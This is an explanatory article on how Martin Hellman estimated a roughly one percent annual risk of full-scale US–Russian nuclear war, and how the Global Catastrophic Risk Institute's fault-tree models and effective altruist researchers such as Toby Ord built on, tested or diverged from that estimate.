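# How existential risk researchers have used Martin Hellman's nuclear war probability estimates

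## Hellman's calculation and the one percent figure

In 2008 the American engineer Martin Hellman estimated how often nuclear deterrence fails. He defined failure as a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, one that uses large parts of both arsenals, after the threat of retaliation stops restraining them. His best-known figure for this "failure rate of deterrence" is about one percent per year. Researchers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, have since borrowed the figure, rebuilt the reasoning behind it or reached similar numbers without it. The figure does not address whether a full-scale nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe.

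Hellman is a professor emeritus at Stanford and a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, which secures internet traffic. According to *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), his exchange with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, he turned to nuclear risk in the early 1980s, when he saw little point in new algorithms if nobody was likely to be around in 50 or 100 years. He wanted a number because opponents of any change in nuclear policy kept calling the change too risky. In a physics society's newsletter in May 2008, Hellman reported that a literature search and talks with experts had turned up no estimate of the existing policy's risk to compare the alternatives with.

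### Yearly rates and accident chains

An annual probability is the chance that an event happens at least once in a given year. If that chance, *p*, stays the same from year to year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one percent a year, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63% over a century and 57% over 85 years, roughly the life expectancy of a child born today. Adding the annual probabilities gives a good approximation only while the total is small. Over ten years the chance is 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%, but over fifty years it is just under 40%, not the 50% that Vice gave in an article on Hellman's estimate. Bunn (2026), a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, illustrates how even small risks accumulate in a set of slides titled *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, using an annual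 rate of one in a thousand, which compounds to 9.5% over a century.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, though Hellman knows the risk varies. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2021 book chapter, he guesses that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence. He keeps the constant rate because nobody can tell when the next such month will come.

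Nobody can measure the rate of full-scale nuclear war by counting past cases, since there have been none. Engineers have the same difficulty with reactor meltdowns, so they use probabilistic risk analysis. They break the catastrophe into an accident chain, a sequence of steps that must all occur. They estimate a yearly rate for the first step, called the initiating event, and a conditional probability for each later step, which is the chance that it happens given that the previous step has happened. Multiplying these numbers gives the yearly rate of the catastrophe by that route.

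Hellman illustrates the method with the Concorde that crashed in July 2000. A burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, so the fleet looked perfectly safe on its record. But its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Analysts could have measured how often these first two steps occurred years before the crash.

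A full analysis would cover many chains of events in a diagram called a fault tree. The analyst multiplies the conditional probabilities of steps that must all occur, which the tree joins with AND gates, and adds the yearly probabilities of alternative routes to the same outcome, which it joins with OR gates. The addition is nearly exact when the routes are rare and independent. In 2008 Hellman calculated the probability of one route.

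### The 2008 chain

Hellman's calculation appears in the appendix to his paper *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, published in the magazine of an American engineering honour society. Working alone, he considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba like that of October 1962, when the United States blockaded the island after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. He explained the steps again in plainer language in a 2012 Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

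| Step | Basis | Value | Yearly rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event involving Cuba | 3 events in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% |
| The event becomes a major crisis | 1 of the 3 did | 1/3 | 2% |
| The crisis leads to first use of a nuclear weapon | Participants' statements | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| First use leads to full-scale war | Judgement | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The first of the three initiating events was the American deployment of nuclear missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the 1962 crisis. The second was President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, to stop what his administration saw as a flow of arms to insurgents in El Salvador. Lifting the earlier blockade was part of the deal that removed the Soviet missiles, so Hellman thought Moscow might have threatened to bring them back. The third was the American plan for a missile defence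 system in eastern Europe. Its link with Cuba became clearer in July 2008, a few months after the paper came out, when, according to Hellman, figures in the Russian military responded to the plan by threatening to base nuclear-capable bombers on the island.

Hellman used one third because only the Turkish deployment produced a major crisis. He considered whether that was too high, since governments might have learned from 1962, but he took the two later episodes as evidence that they had not learned enough, and he let the two considerations cancel out. The resulting 2% a year means one crisis like Cuba's every fifty years, on average. He conceded that 1% or 4% would be as easy to defend and thought the choice made little difference to the conclusion.

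There are no historical data for the third step, because no one has used a nuclear weapon against a country able to respond in kind. Hellman instead relied on what he called a crude form of expert elicitation, the pooling of informed opinions. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that he would not live to see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds were about one in a hundred, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled no real fear of a nuclear exchange. These statements support estimates from 1% to 50%, but Hellman raised the lower bound to 10%.

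Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's estimates because of what the two men had not known. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to surface near Cuba, and it emerged only in 2002 that the submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes. According to a member of one crew, the captain ordered his torpedo armed before another officer dissuaded him. The Soviet force on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion, and several of Kennedy's advisers and generals were pressing for an invasion with little or no thought that such weapons might be there. This is a good reason to distrust the two optimistic estimates, but it is weaker support for Kennedy's figure, since he knew neither fact and was also guessing. The statements also do not clearly concern the first use of nuclear weapons. The Stanford University handout concedes that they could refer to a conventional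 war between the superpowers or to an all-out nuclear one, and treats the two ambiguities as roughly offsetting.

In the 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls using a range of 1% to 50% for the step from crisis to nuclear use. The published result shows that the lower bound was actually 10%, because a lower bound of 1% would have made the bottom of the final range 0.002% a year, a tenth of the figure he printed. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman 2009), a Stanford account from the year after the paper, also gives 10% to 50%.

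The last step was the hardest to support with evidence. Hellman suspected that Kennedy and McNamara had full-scale war in mind, in which case the 0.2% to 1% in the third row would be the final estimate. But to avoid seeming alarmist, he applied a second factor of 10% to 50%. At the low end, 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. At the high end, 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.005, or 0.5% a year. Over a 78-year life, the risk is between 1.5% and about one in three.

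Hellman compared the range with the design standard for a modern nuclear power plant, a chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001% a year. By that measure, everyone faces a risk equivalent to living near at least 200 to 5,000 such plants. *IEEE Spectrum* asked J. Wesley Hines, a professor of nuclear engineering, to check the appendix. In remarks that Slashdot reproduced, he found the methods justified and the reasons for the inputs logical, but added that others could dispute the numbers because the events they are based on are so rare.

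### From half a percent to one percent

The chain's upper limit is 0.5% a year. Hellman holds the one percent figure on other grounds, and he was open about this. An online post, *[LINK] Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman*, reproduces the passage of the appendix in which he remarks that the upper limit is "within a factor of two of my estimate" for all sources together, "on the order of one percent per year". This comparison makes the two estimates look closer than they are, because it uses only the top of the chain's range. The bottom is fifty times smaller than one percent, and the midpoint is 0.1% a year on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for a product of uncertain factors.

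Other routes to war have to account for the rest of the one percent annual risk. The appendix mentions nuclear terrorism and malfunctions in command and control, and the handout adds a crisis over Georgia. Together, these routes must carry as much risk as the Cuban route if that route's risk is 0.5% a year, or 49 times as much if it is 0.02%. The 2008 calculation leaves them out, so their share is a matter of judgement, and Vice was right to report that Hellman preferred one percent although he had less support for it.

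Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it omits other routes to nuclear war. He did so in the newsletter and in the abstract of an October 2008 talk, CISAC's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). But the range is sure to be a lower bound only if his inputs from the Cuban Missile Crisis are not too high. Overstating the chance of escalation would raise the total, possibly by more than omitting other triggers lowers it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, later modelled the risk of a nuclear war begun in response to a false alarm. It drew on Hellman's analysis for the probability of a crisis between the United States and Russia, and on other sources for other parts of the model.

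By 2020 Hellman had stopped relying on the chain for his main estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to a National Academies study of nuclear risk, Hellman (2020) credits James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory with pointing out that a simpler argument better suited the state of knowledge. It estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. If 10% a year is too high and 0.1% is too low, the estimate is 1%. Such an estimate covers about half a power of ten on either side, which is why Hellman gives the range as roughly 0.3% to 3%.

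The historical record is evidence against an annual risk of ten percent. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without a nuclear war is 0.9⁶⁰, or less than one in 500. (In 2022 Hellman gave one in 400, using a slightly different model in which wars arrive at random moments rather than at most once a year.) This half of the argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on a view about any particular crisis. But the same record provides little evidence about the lower rates. The chance of sixty years without a nuclear war is 55% at one percent a year and 94% at a tenth of a percent.

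Hellman therefore has to base the lower limit on crises. He reasons that a rate of 0.1% would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war became likely. There has been one crisis on the scale of 1962 in 66 years, so there would be about fifteen in a thousand years. Hellman and Cerf round this to ten and add a hundred lesser crises, like the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–1996 or the Russian–Georgian war of 2008. Hellman finds it hard to believe that the world would survive all of them.

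In 2022 Hellman put the chance that a crisis like 1962 ends in full-scale war at more than 10%, which is in the upper part of the 1% to 25% range implied by his 2008 factors. Fifteen such crises in a thousand years, at exactly 10% each, would give a 79% chance of at least one war. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives 63% over the same period, so the two estimates hardly conflict. One such crisis every 66 years at 10% comes to 0.15% a year. For the annual risk to reach one percent, either each great crisis must be several times more dangerous, as Kennedy's odds imply, or lesser crises and accidents must contribute most of the total.

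Hellman also defends the one percent figure by pointing to people who agree with it. He told the National Academies that he had informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and that the vast majority found ten percent too high and 0.1% too low. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that when he asks how long deterrence will last, almost everyone thinks ten years is too short and a thousand too long. William Perry, a former defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, told him in June 2021 that he agreed with one percent. Perry's agreement is some evidence for the figure, but the poll records what feels plausible to people who mostly have no special knowledge of the subject, and a choice between ten, a hundred and a thousand years steers them towards the middle. Cerf thinks the risk is unacceptable but would rather not use the number, since people can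 twist an estimate to support whatever conclusion they want.

Hellman also revises his method in the 2021 chapter. He now prefers to merge the first two steps of the old chain into a single rate of major crises, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He would also replace his intervals with probability distributions drawn from many experts, and aim for accurate inputs instead of the conservative ones he had chosen earlier to avoid looking alarmist.

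### After the invasion of Ukraine

Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, restated the estimate as a game of Russian roulette. He wrote that before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the world was pulling the trigger of a six-chambered gun about once every fifteen years. One sixth divided by fifteen is 1.1% a year, close to his earlier figure. He judged that during the war the world was pulling the trigger about once a year, which makes the annual probability about 17%.

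That is higher than the ten percent he had ruled out, but the two are consistent because the ten percent was a ceiling on the long-run average and the 17% applies only while the war lasts. Four years at that rate would still give a 52% chance of a major nuclear war. Hellman supports the 17% figure with the views of Perry and other security experts, and with the extent of American involvement, including intelligence that helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet. However, Perry's warning concerned the use of a single weapon. So does an American intelligence estimate, cited by Bunn, of a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Turning either into a probability of full-scale war requires an estimate for the last link in the 2008 chain, for which Hellman had the least evidence.

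Hellman was still using the fifteen-year comparison in an InfoWorld interview in February 2024. In the part Slashdot excerpted, he called for more international cooperation because, he said, states were attacking one another's computer networks and building artificial intelligence into their weapons.

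## How the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute rebuilt the model

Hellman had asked other scientists to follow his preliminary estimate with deeper risk analyses. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Tony Barrett and Seth Baum founded, did some of this work. They accept Hellman's accident-chain method but think all his inputs should be ranges, including those he took from history, and that the model should cover more than one route to war.

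*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler 2013) applied the method to inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Such a war begins when one state mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. The study leaves out deliberate first strikes and launches that leaders did not order. In 1986 Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott had estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, but not how often crises occur. The GCRI team combined their work with Hellman's, which estimated the frequency of crises but not of false alarms.

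### How a false alarm becomes a war

Barrett and colleagues modelled the American warning procedure and assumed Russia's is roughly equivalent. When a satellite or radar picks up a possible missile launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor supports the warning, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the threat is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president and the defence secretary. These two must decide whether to launch before an incoming strike could prevent a coordinated response.

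Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. It is not known to have ever held an attack conference. The nearest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile and Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, on how American officers weighed the signs of an attack. The officers gave strategic intelligence as much weight as satellites or radar, and positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence is already alarming, so an alarm from one sensor may be enough for a warning to reach the country's leaders. The GCRI team therefore treated a single-sensor alarm as serious if officers could not explain it before the leaders'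 decision time ran out.

If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). For Russia in a crisis, facing an apparent attack by land-based missiles, the study's central values are 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm and 16 minutes to decide, so about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved when the decision time ran out. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast, the decision time is close to zero and almost every alarm would still be unresolved.

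At the top of the fault tree, an OR gate joins launches in calm periods with launches in crises. Below it, AND gates require a false alarm, its escalation to an attack conference and a decision to launch. The false alarms come either from ordinary causes, such as a faulty computer chip, or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other state.

The team gave each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer drew one value from each distribution, calculated the yearly rate of war and repeated the process 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the yearly rate is, given the uncertainty in the inputs.

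The launch decision was the hardest input to estimate, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. The team first treated every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* occasions without a launch, Bayes' rule turns this into the distribution *f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which has a mean of 1/(*n* + 2). They counted one such occasion in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, and none in crises, so the mean launch probability is one third in calm periods and one half in crises.

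These are high probabilities for a decision to start a nuclear war, and they reflect the shortage of cases more than anything known about leaders. The authors acknowledge that such methods are better at producing ranges than best estimates. They used the same formula to estimate how likely an ordinary alarm is to be promoted to an attack conference. As a result, if there have been fewer serious alarms in the past, each one looks more likely to reach that level, which partly cancels the benefit of having fewer.

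### What came from Hellman

Hellman's main contribution to the model is the yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia. Barrett and colleagues gave it a triangular distribution from 0 to 6%, with a peak at 2%. The peak is Hellman's rate of one crisis in fifty years, and the upper limit is his rate of three initiating events in fifty years. The team added the lower limit of zero to allow for the possibility that such crises can no longer happen. They also cite Hellman for the shortest length of a crisis, 13 days, and use 30 days as the longest. The inputs on alarms, decision times and launches come from other sources.

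Hellman used 6% as the rate of events that might lead to a crisis, and two of his three events did not lead to one. The GCRI model uses it as the highest possible rate of crises themselves. This makes the distribution lopsided, with a mean of 2.7% and two thirds of the draws above Hellman's 2%. Barrett and colleagues defend the upper limit by noting that it roughly matches a count that includes several other military alerts as crises. These alerts include the American one during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, though they think it was arguably less dangerous than the 1962 crisis.

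Hellman's numbers also covered only Cuba, as his Stanford University handout shows, while the GCRI model requires a rate for crises anywhere. This difference has little effect on the peak if the 1962 crisis was the only one of its kind in the world. It affects the upper limit more, because Hellman chose his three events for their connection with Cuba, and a worldwide search for events that might have led to a crisis would find more than three.

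Barrett and colleagues were more concerned about an overestimate. They warned that the crisis rate is probably too high because it comes mostly from the Cold War, which lasted about four decades, while post-Soviet Russia had existed for only two. One might expect fewer crises with Russia than with the Soviet Union. They added that relations could get worse again, and Russia annexed Crimea the year after the paper came out. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that 2% described the risk in 2013, but a weaker reason to lower a long-run average.

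### Results

The team ran the model under two assumptions. In the base case, leaders might believe a false alarm and launch at any time, while in the alternative they would do so only during a crisis.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

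The means are higher than the medians because a minority of draws combine several dangerous values and produce very high rates. In *New Paper*, his announcement of the study on GCRI's website, Baum wrote that the annual probability was hard to summarise without giving readers a false sense of precision. Luisa Rodriguez later drew on the 0.9% median in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* (2019).

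In the base case, about half of the mean risk comes from crises, although the average inputs put the two countries in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time. The rest comes from calm periods, assuming that leaders would ever launch during one. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a day of calm. Nuclear terrorism adds little to the risk, since it causes false alarms at the highest level at a median rate of 0.06% a year in the base case, compared with 1% for ordinary causes.

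The team also used the model to compare policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If launches can happen only in a crisis, the same policy would lower the median from 0.3% to 0.03%. In that case the risk is roughly proportional to the crisis rate, so the tenfold reduction does not depend on whether Hellman's rate is right. The comparison is therefore more reliable than the annual probabilities, although it still depends on the estimates of decision time.

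### The comparison with one percent

Barrett and colleagues checked their model against Hellman's estimate. They called their base-case median of 0.9% approximately equivalent to his one percent, but noted that his figure covers all causes of nuclear war between the two countries and theirs covers only inadvertent war. This difference undermines the match, because if inadvertent war accounts for 0.9% a year, a one percent total leaves only 0.1% for everything else, including deliberate escalation in a crisis like that of 1962. Either the total is well above one percent or the risk of inadvertent war is well below 0.9%.

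How closely the estimates match also depends on which result one picks. Barrett and colleagues say Hellman's implicit assumptions are closer to the version in which leaders launch only during a crisis, which has a median of 0.3% and a mean of 1%. All four medians and means fall within the range of roughly 0.3% to 3% that Hellman later gave for his estimate, so the two models agree on the order of magnitude. But this is a weak test, since the base case's 90% interval is also compatible with an estimate ten times smaller than Hellman's or five times larger.

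Much of the GCRI model is new, because Hellman did not estimate the rate of false alarms or the chance that a leader would respond to one. But the GCRI estimate is not fully independent of Hellman's, since both depend on how often crises occur and the GCRI team took that rate from him. If the true crisis rate were half as high, the GCRI model's mean would fall by half in the version that allows launches only during a crisis, and by about a quarter in the base case.

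The two models also differ on how likely a crisis is to lead to war. Dividing GCRI's crisis-only mean of 1% a year by its mean crisis rate of 2.7% gives a nearly 40% chance that a crisis leads to inadvertent war. Hellman's 2008 factors imply a 1% to 25% chance that a crisis leads to full-scale war by any path. GCRI's medians give a chance closer to 12%, so the most pessimistic draws account for much of the difference. The GCRI model reaches an annual figure similar to Hellman's partly because it uses a high probability of launch where there is no evidence.

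The GCRI model also omits Hellman's last step, from the first use of a nuclear weapon to full-scale war, because in an inadvertent war the side that launches believes the nuclear war has already begun. That reasoning is sound if the false alarm shows a large attack, but less certain if it shows a single missile, as in 1995. Baum and Barrett later conceded that such a war might involve only a few weapons.

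### From one route to fourteen

In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for the American research institute RAND, Barrett added fault trees for a conventional conflict that escalates and for Russia's "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating if the leadership is dead or out of contact. He gave no probabilities. He thanked Hellman among those who had helped or commented.

Two years later, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out to cover every important route to nuclear war between any states. They took Hellman's chain as a starting point and wrote it as an equation:

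λ(war) = λ(initiating event) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here λ is a yearly rate, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the conditional probabilities of a crisis, nuclear use and full-scale war.

Baum and colleagues find three merits in the chain. It lets analysts use more historical data, because initiating events and a crisis have occurred, even though no such crisis has led to nuclear war. It helps people understand how such a war could start and what to watch for. And even if nobody knows the probabilities, it suggests a different remedy at each step, such as avoiding provocations or keeping a crisis from escalating.

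The last two merits are real, but the first is smaller than it looks. Hellman multiplied three events in fifty years by the one in three that became a crisis, which gives one crisis in fifty years. Counting the two milder episodes therefore doesn't change the estimated rate of crises, which supports Hellman's later decision to merge the two steps.

Baum and colleagues also object that Hellman should have used ranges for the initiating events and for P₁, as he did for P₂ and P₃. The future may differ from the past, and three events are a very small sample. They write that with slightly different luck there could have been none, one, five or six. Hellman had conceded that a crisis rate of 1% or 4% would be as easy to defend as 2%, but he did not carry that uncertainty into his result.

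A standard calculation suggests that the objection is strong. If crises occur at random at a constant rate, one crisis in fifty years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with rates from about 0.05% to 11% a year. The top of that interval is more than 200 times the bottom. Hellman's ranges for P₂ and P₃ together span a factor of only 25, although he had no historical cases for either. By the same calculation, the 6% upper limit of the 2013 triangular distribution was too low if the single crisis is the only evidence.

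The 2018 model has 14 scenarios.

| How the war begins | Scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A state strikes first because of a threat other than a nuclear attack | Direct conventional war, proxy war or crisis, each with intentional or inadvertent escalation | 6 |
| A state takes a nuclear explosion for an attack by another state | Unauthorised detonation; a bomb built by a non-state group; an accident at home; an accident abroad | 4 |
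| A state takes a false alarm for an attack | Military exercise; non-military event; human error; technical fault | 4 |

Hellman's chain falls under the two crisis scenarios in the first row, but covers them for only one pair of countries and one island. Baum and colleagues also define nuclear war more broadly than he does, as any nuclear attack by one state on another. Even with a complete set of numbers, their model would therefore not give the probability of Hellman's full-scale war unless they added his last step.

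The researchers collected 60 historical incidents as evidence for the scenarios. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear at an air defence site in Minnesota triggered an intruder alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at a base in Wisconsin, and nuclear bombers nearly took off before anyone noticed the mistake. They found no incidents for two of the scenarios, inadvertent escalation of a proxy war and an accidental detonation on foreign soil.

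The team's count of each kind of incident is a poor guide to how common that kind is. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *What Are the Odds of Nuclear War?* (2018), Robert de Neufville, who did much of the work on the incidents, called them a convenience sample. For example, the Cuban crisis is well documented, but the team had no incidents from China's nuclear programme.

### Why there is no total

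Baum and colleagues give no total probability. Researchers can learn something from each incident about how often the first steps towards war occur, but to turn this into a probability of war they must judge how close the incident came, and experts disagree about that. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Baum and colleagues concluded that any estimate would for now involve considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. But they think further research could produce an estimate, and one of the next steps they listed was to rate how far each incident went.

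Hellman raised his lower limit for the probability of nuclear use in a crisis from 1% to 10%, partly because a Soviet submarine captain was said to have ordered a nuclear torpedo armed in 1962. Baum and colleagues cite a later interview in which the submarine's communications officer said that the crew had never been close to launching it on purpose, though there was a danger of an accident. If he was right, the incident is weaker evidence for the 10% figure, but the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on Cuba still support it.

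Baum said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he still did not know whether to worry more about intentional war or war by accident or error. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 2013 comparison, in which inadvertent war makes up nine tenths of Hellman's total. Baum thought the risk was probably higher in 2018 than ten years earlier, because relations between nuclear powers had worsened.

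The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute still features the 2018 model on its page about nuclear war. In October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Baum responded to Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, who had argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. According to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, Baum replied that this was a criticism of frequentist methods, which derive probabilities from how often something has happened. He favoured Bayesian methods, which start from a prior judgement and revise it as evidence comes in. The 2013 model used this approach for the launch decision, but it had only one case for calm periods and none for crises, so its estimate depended mostly on the prior.

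## Toby Ord and effective altruist estimates

Hellman and the GCRI researchers studied how likely a nuclear war is. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, also ask how likely such a war is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The existential risk from nuclear war depends on both probabilities.

### Ord's one in a thousand

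Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, gave the best-known estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), a podcast interview, he broke this down into a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. He had expected a higher figure before researching the book.

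Spread evenly over a hundred years, 5% is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Hellman's rate. In the interview, Ord did not derive the 5% and did not mention Hellman or GCRI when discussing nuclear war. He agreed when Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that the figure came mainly from geopolitical judgements about who might go to war. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he has also presented the 1 in 1,000 estimate alongside a review of past close calls.

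Ord explained the 2% more fully. The main known danger is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, thought it could cause human extinction, but Ord was impressed that the scientists who study it today do not see how it could. New Zealand, for example, is an unlikely target, and its people could fish and perhaps keep an industrial society going.

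Most of the remaining risk comes from things nobody has modelled. Nobody suggested nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, so Ord thinks scientists may have missed other effects. A future arms race could also produce arsenals ten or a hundred times larger, for instance if states expected to lose 99% of their weapons in a first strike.

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He told Robert Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. He found 10% hard to believe, because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times. Wiblin pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution.

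Hellman's rate implies a 63% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century. At that rate, Ord's total of 1 in 1,000 would mean that about one such war in 630 is an existential catastrophe, but Ord assumes one in 50 (2%). If he kept that assumption and adopted Hellman's rate, his total would rise to 1.3%, or about 1 in 79. (Both calculations count at most one war in the century.) Hellman's rate is therefore compatible with Ord's total only if nuclear war is much less likely to be an existential catastrophe than Ord thinks.

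Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, quoted this in his 2020 post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* and thought that even a factor of three was too confident on such a subject. A reader replied that a factor of three is what rounding to the nearest power of ten allows, as in Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3%. Replacing 5% with 63% multiplies Ord's total by nearly 13, which is well outside his range and too large a difference for rounding to explain.

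### From nuclear war to extinction

Estimates of the harm from a nuclear war differ even more than estimates of its likelihood. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a database. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, gave a much lower estimate, which Aird interprets as a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction if a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.

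If every full-scale war is as bad as the one Oman considered, multiplying Hellman's 63% by Oman's higher figure gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 16,000 over a century. A researcher could therefore accept Hellman's rate and still put the risk of extinction far below Ord's total.

Hellman's work contributed indirectly to the highest nuclear estimate in the database. In 2018 David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. Aird notes that Denkenberger based the probability of war on GCRI's 2013 study, which took its crisis rate from Hellman. To estimate the damage, Denkenberger sent a survey to 31 researchers and got seven responses, including his own.

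An annual figure of 0.29% compounds to about 25% over a century, roughly 250 times Ord's figure. Denkenberger's measure also counts partial losses of potential, but most of the difference comes from the survey. Even if he used GCRI's mean of 2% a year for the probability of war, each war would reduce humanity's potential by about a seventh. Anders Sandberg, another existential risk researcher, adapted the same model and got about 0.05% a year.

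Other effective altruists argue that nuclear war is a negligible extinction risk even if it is as likely as Hellman thinks. A calculation from 2024 multiplies three numbers:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war | 1.3% a year | Public forecasts of a 29% chance by 2050 |
| The world then cannot grow enough food | 4% | Forecasts of the war's size and models of soot and harvests |
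| The shortage leads to human extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | Typical lifespan of a mammal species |

The product is about 6 in 10 billion a year, some 18,000 times lower than the annual equivalent of Ord's estimate for the century. Yet the first two steps give a 0.055% annual chance of a war that endangers the world's food supply, almost the same as Ord's rate for full-scale war. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the last step, which Ord puts at 2%.

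The one-in-a-million figure is hard to defend. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so an average species has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any given year. Critics objected that this rate applies to ordinary times and gives no information about a species whose food supply has just failed. The reply was that humans would be in the position of an average mammal only during such a shortage, but this is an analogy, and the figure is not based on any evidence about famine.

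Critics also objected that the calculation gives too little weight to the chance that its model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 0.001%, the average risk is at least 0.0001%, however small the risk is in the other 90% of cases. Defenders of the low figure answer that a model that predicts a high extinction risk deserves little weight, because no past war has come close to killing everyone. But none of those wars was fought with today's nuclear arsenals, so the record cannot justify near-certainty that the risk is so low.

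These objections don't establish Ord's 2%, which is also a judgement about effects that nobody has observed. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median of 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, and specialists gave 0.55%. Ord's 0.1% falls between them, although it covers a longer period and includes collapse without extinction.

Some effective altruists who think the direct extinction risk is tiny still expect a nuclear war to do lasting damage. It could destroy international cooperation, release stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in control of the most powerful AI. Ord allows for indirect harm in a separate estimate. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is 17 times his figure for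 nuclear war, though the larger figure covers all great-power wars.

### Rodriguez's averages

In a 2019 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, Luisa Rodriguez estimated the probability of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Her sources do not include Hellman. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis added his 2008 paper as another estimate of about 1% a year.

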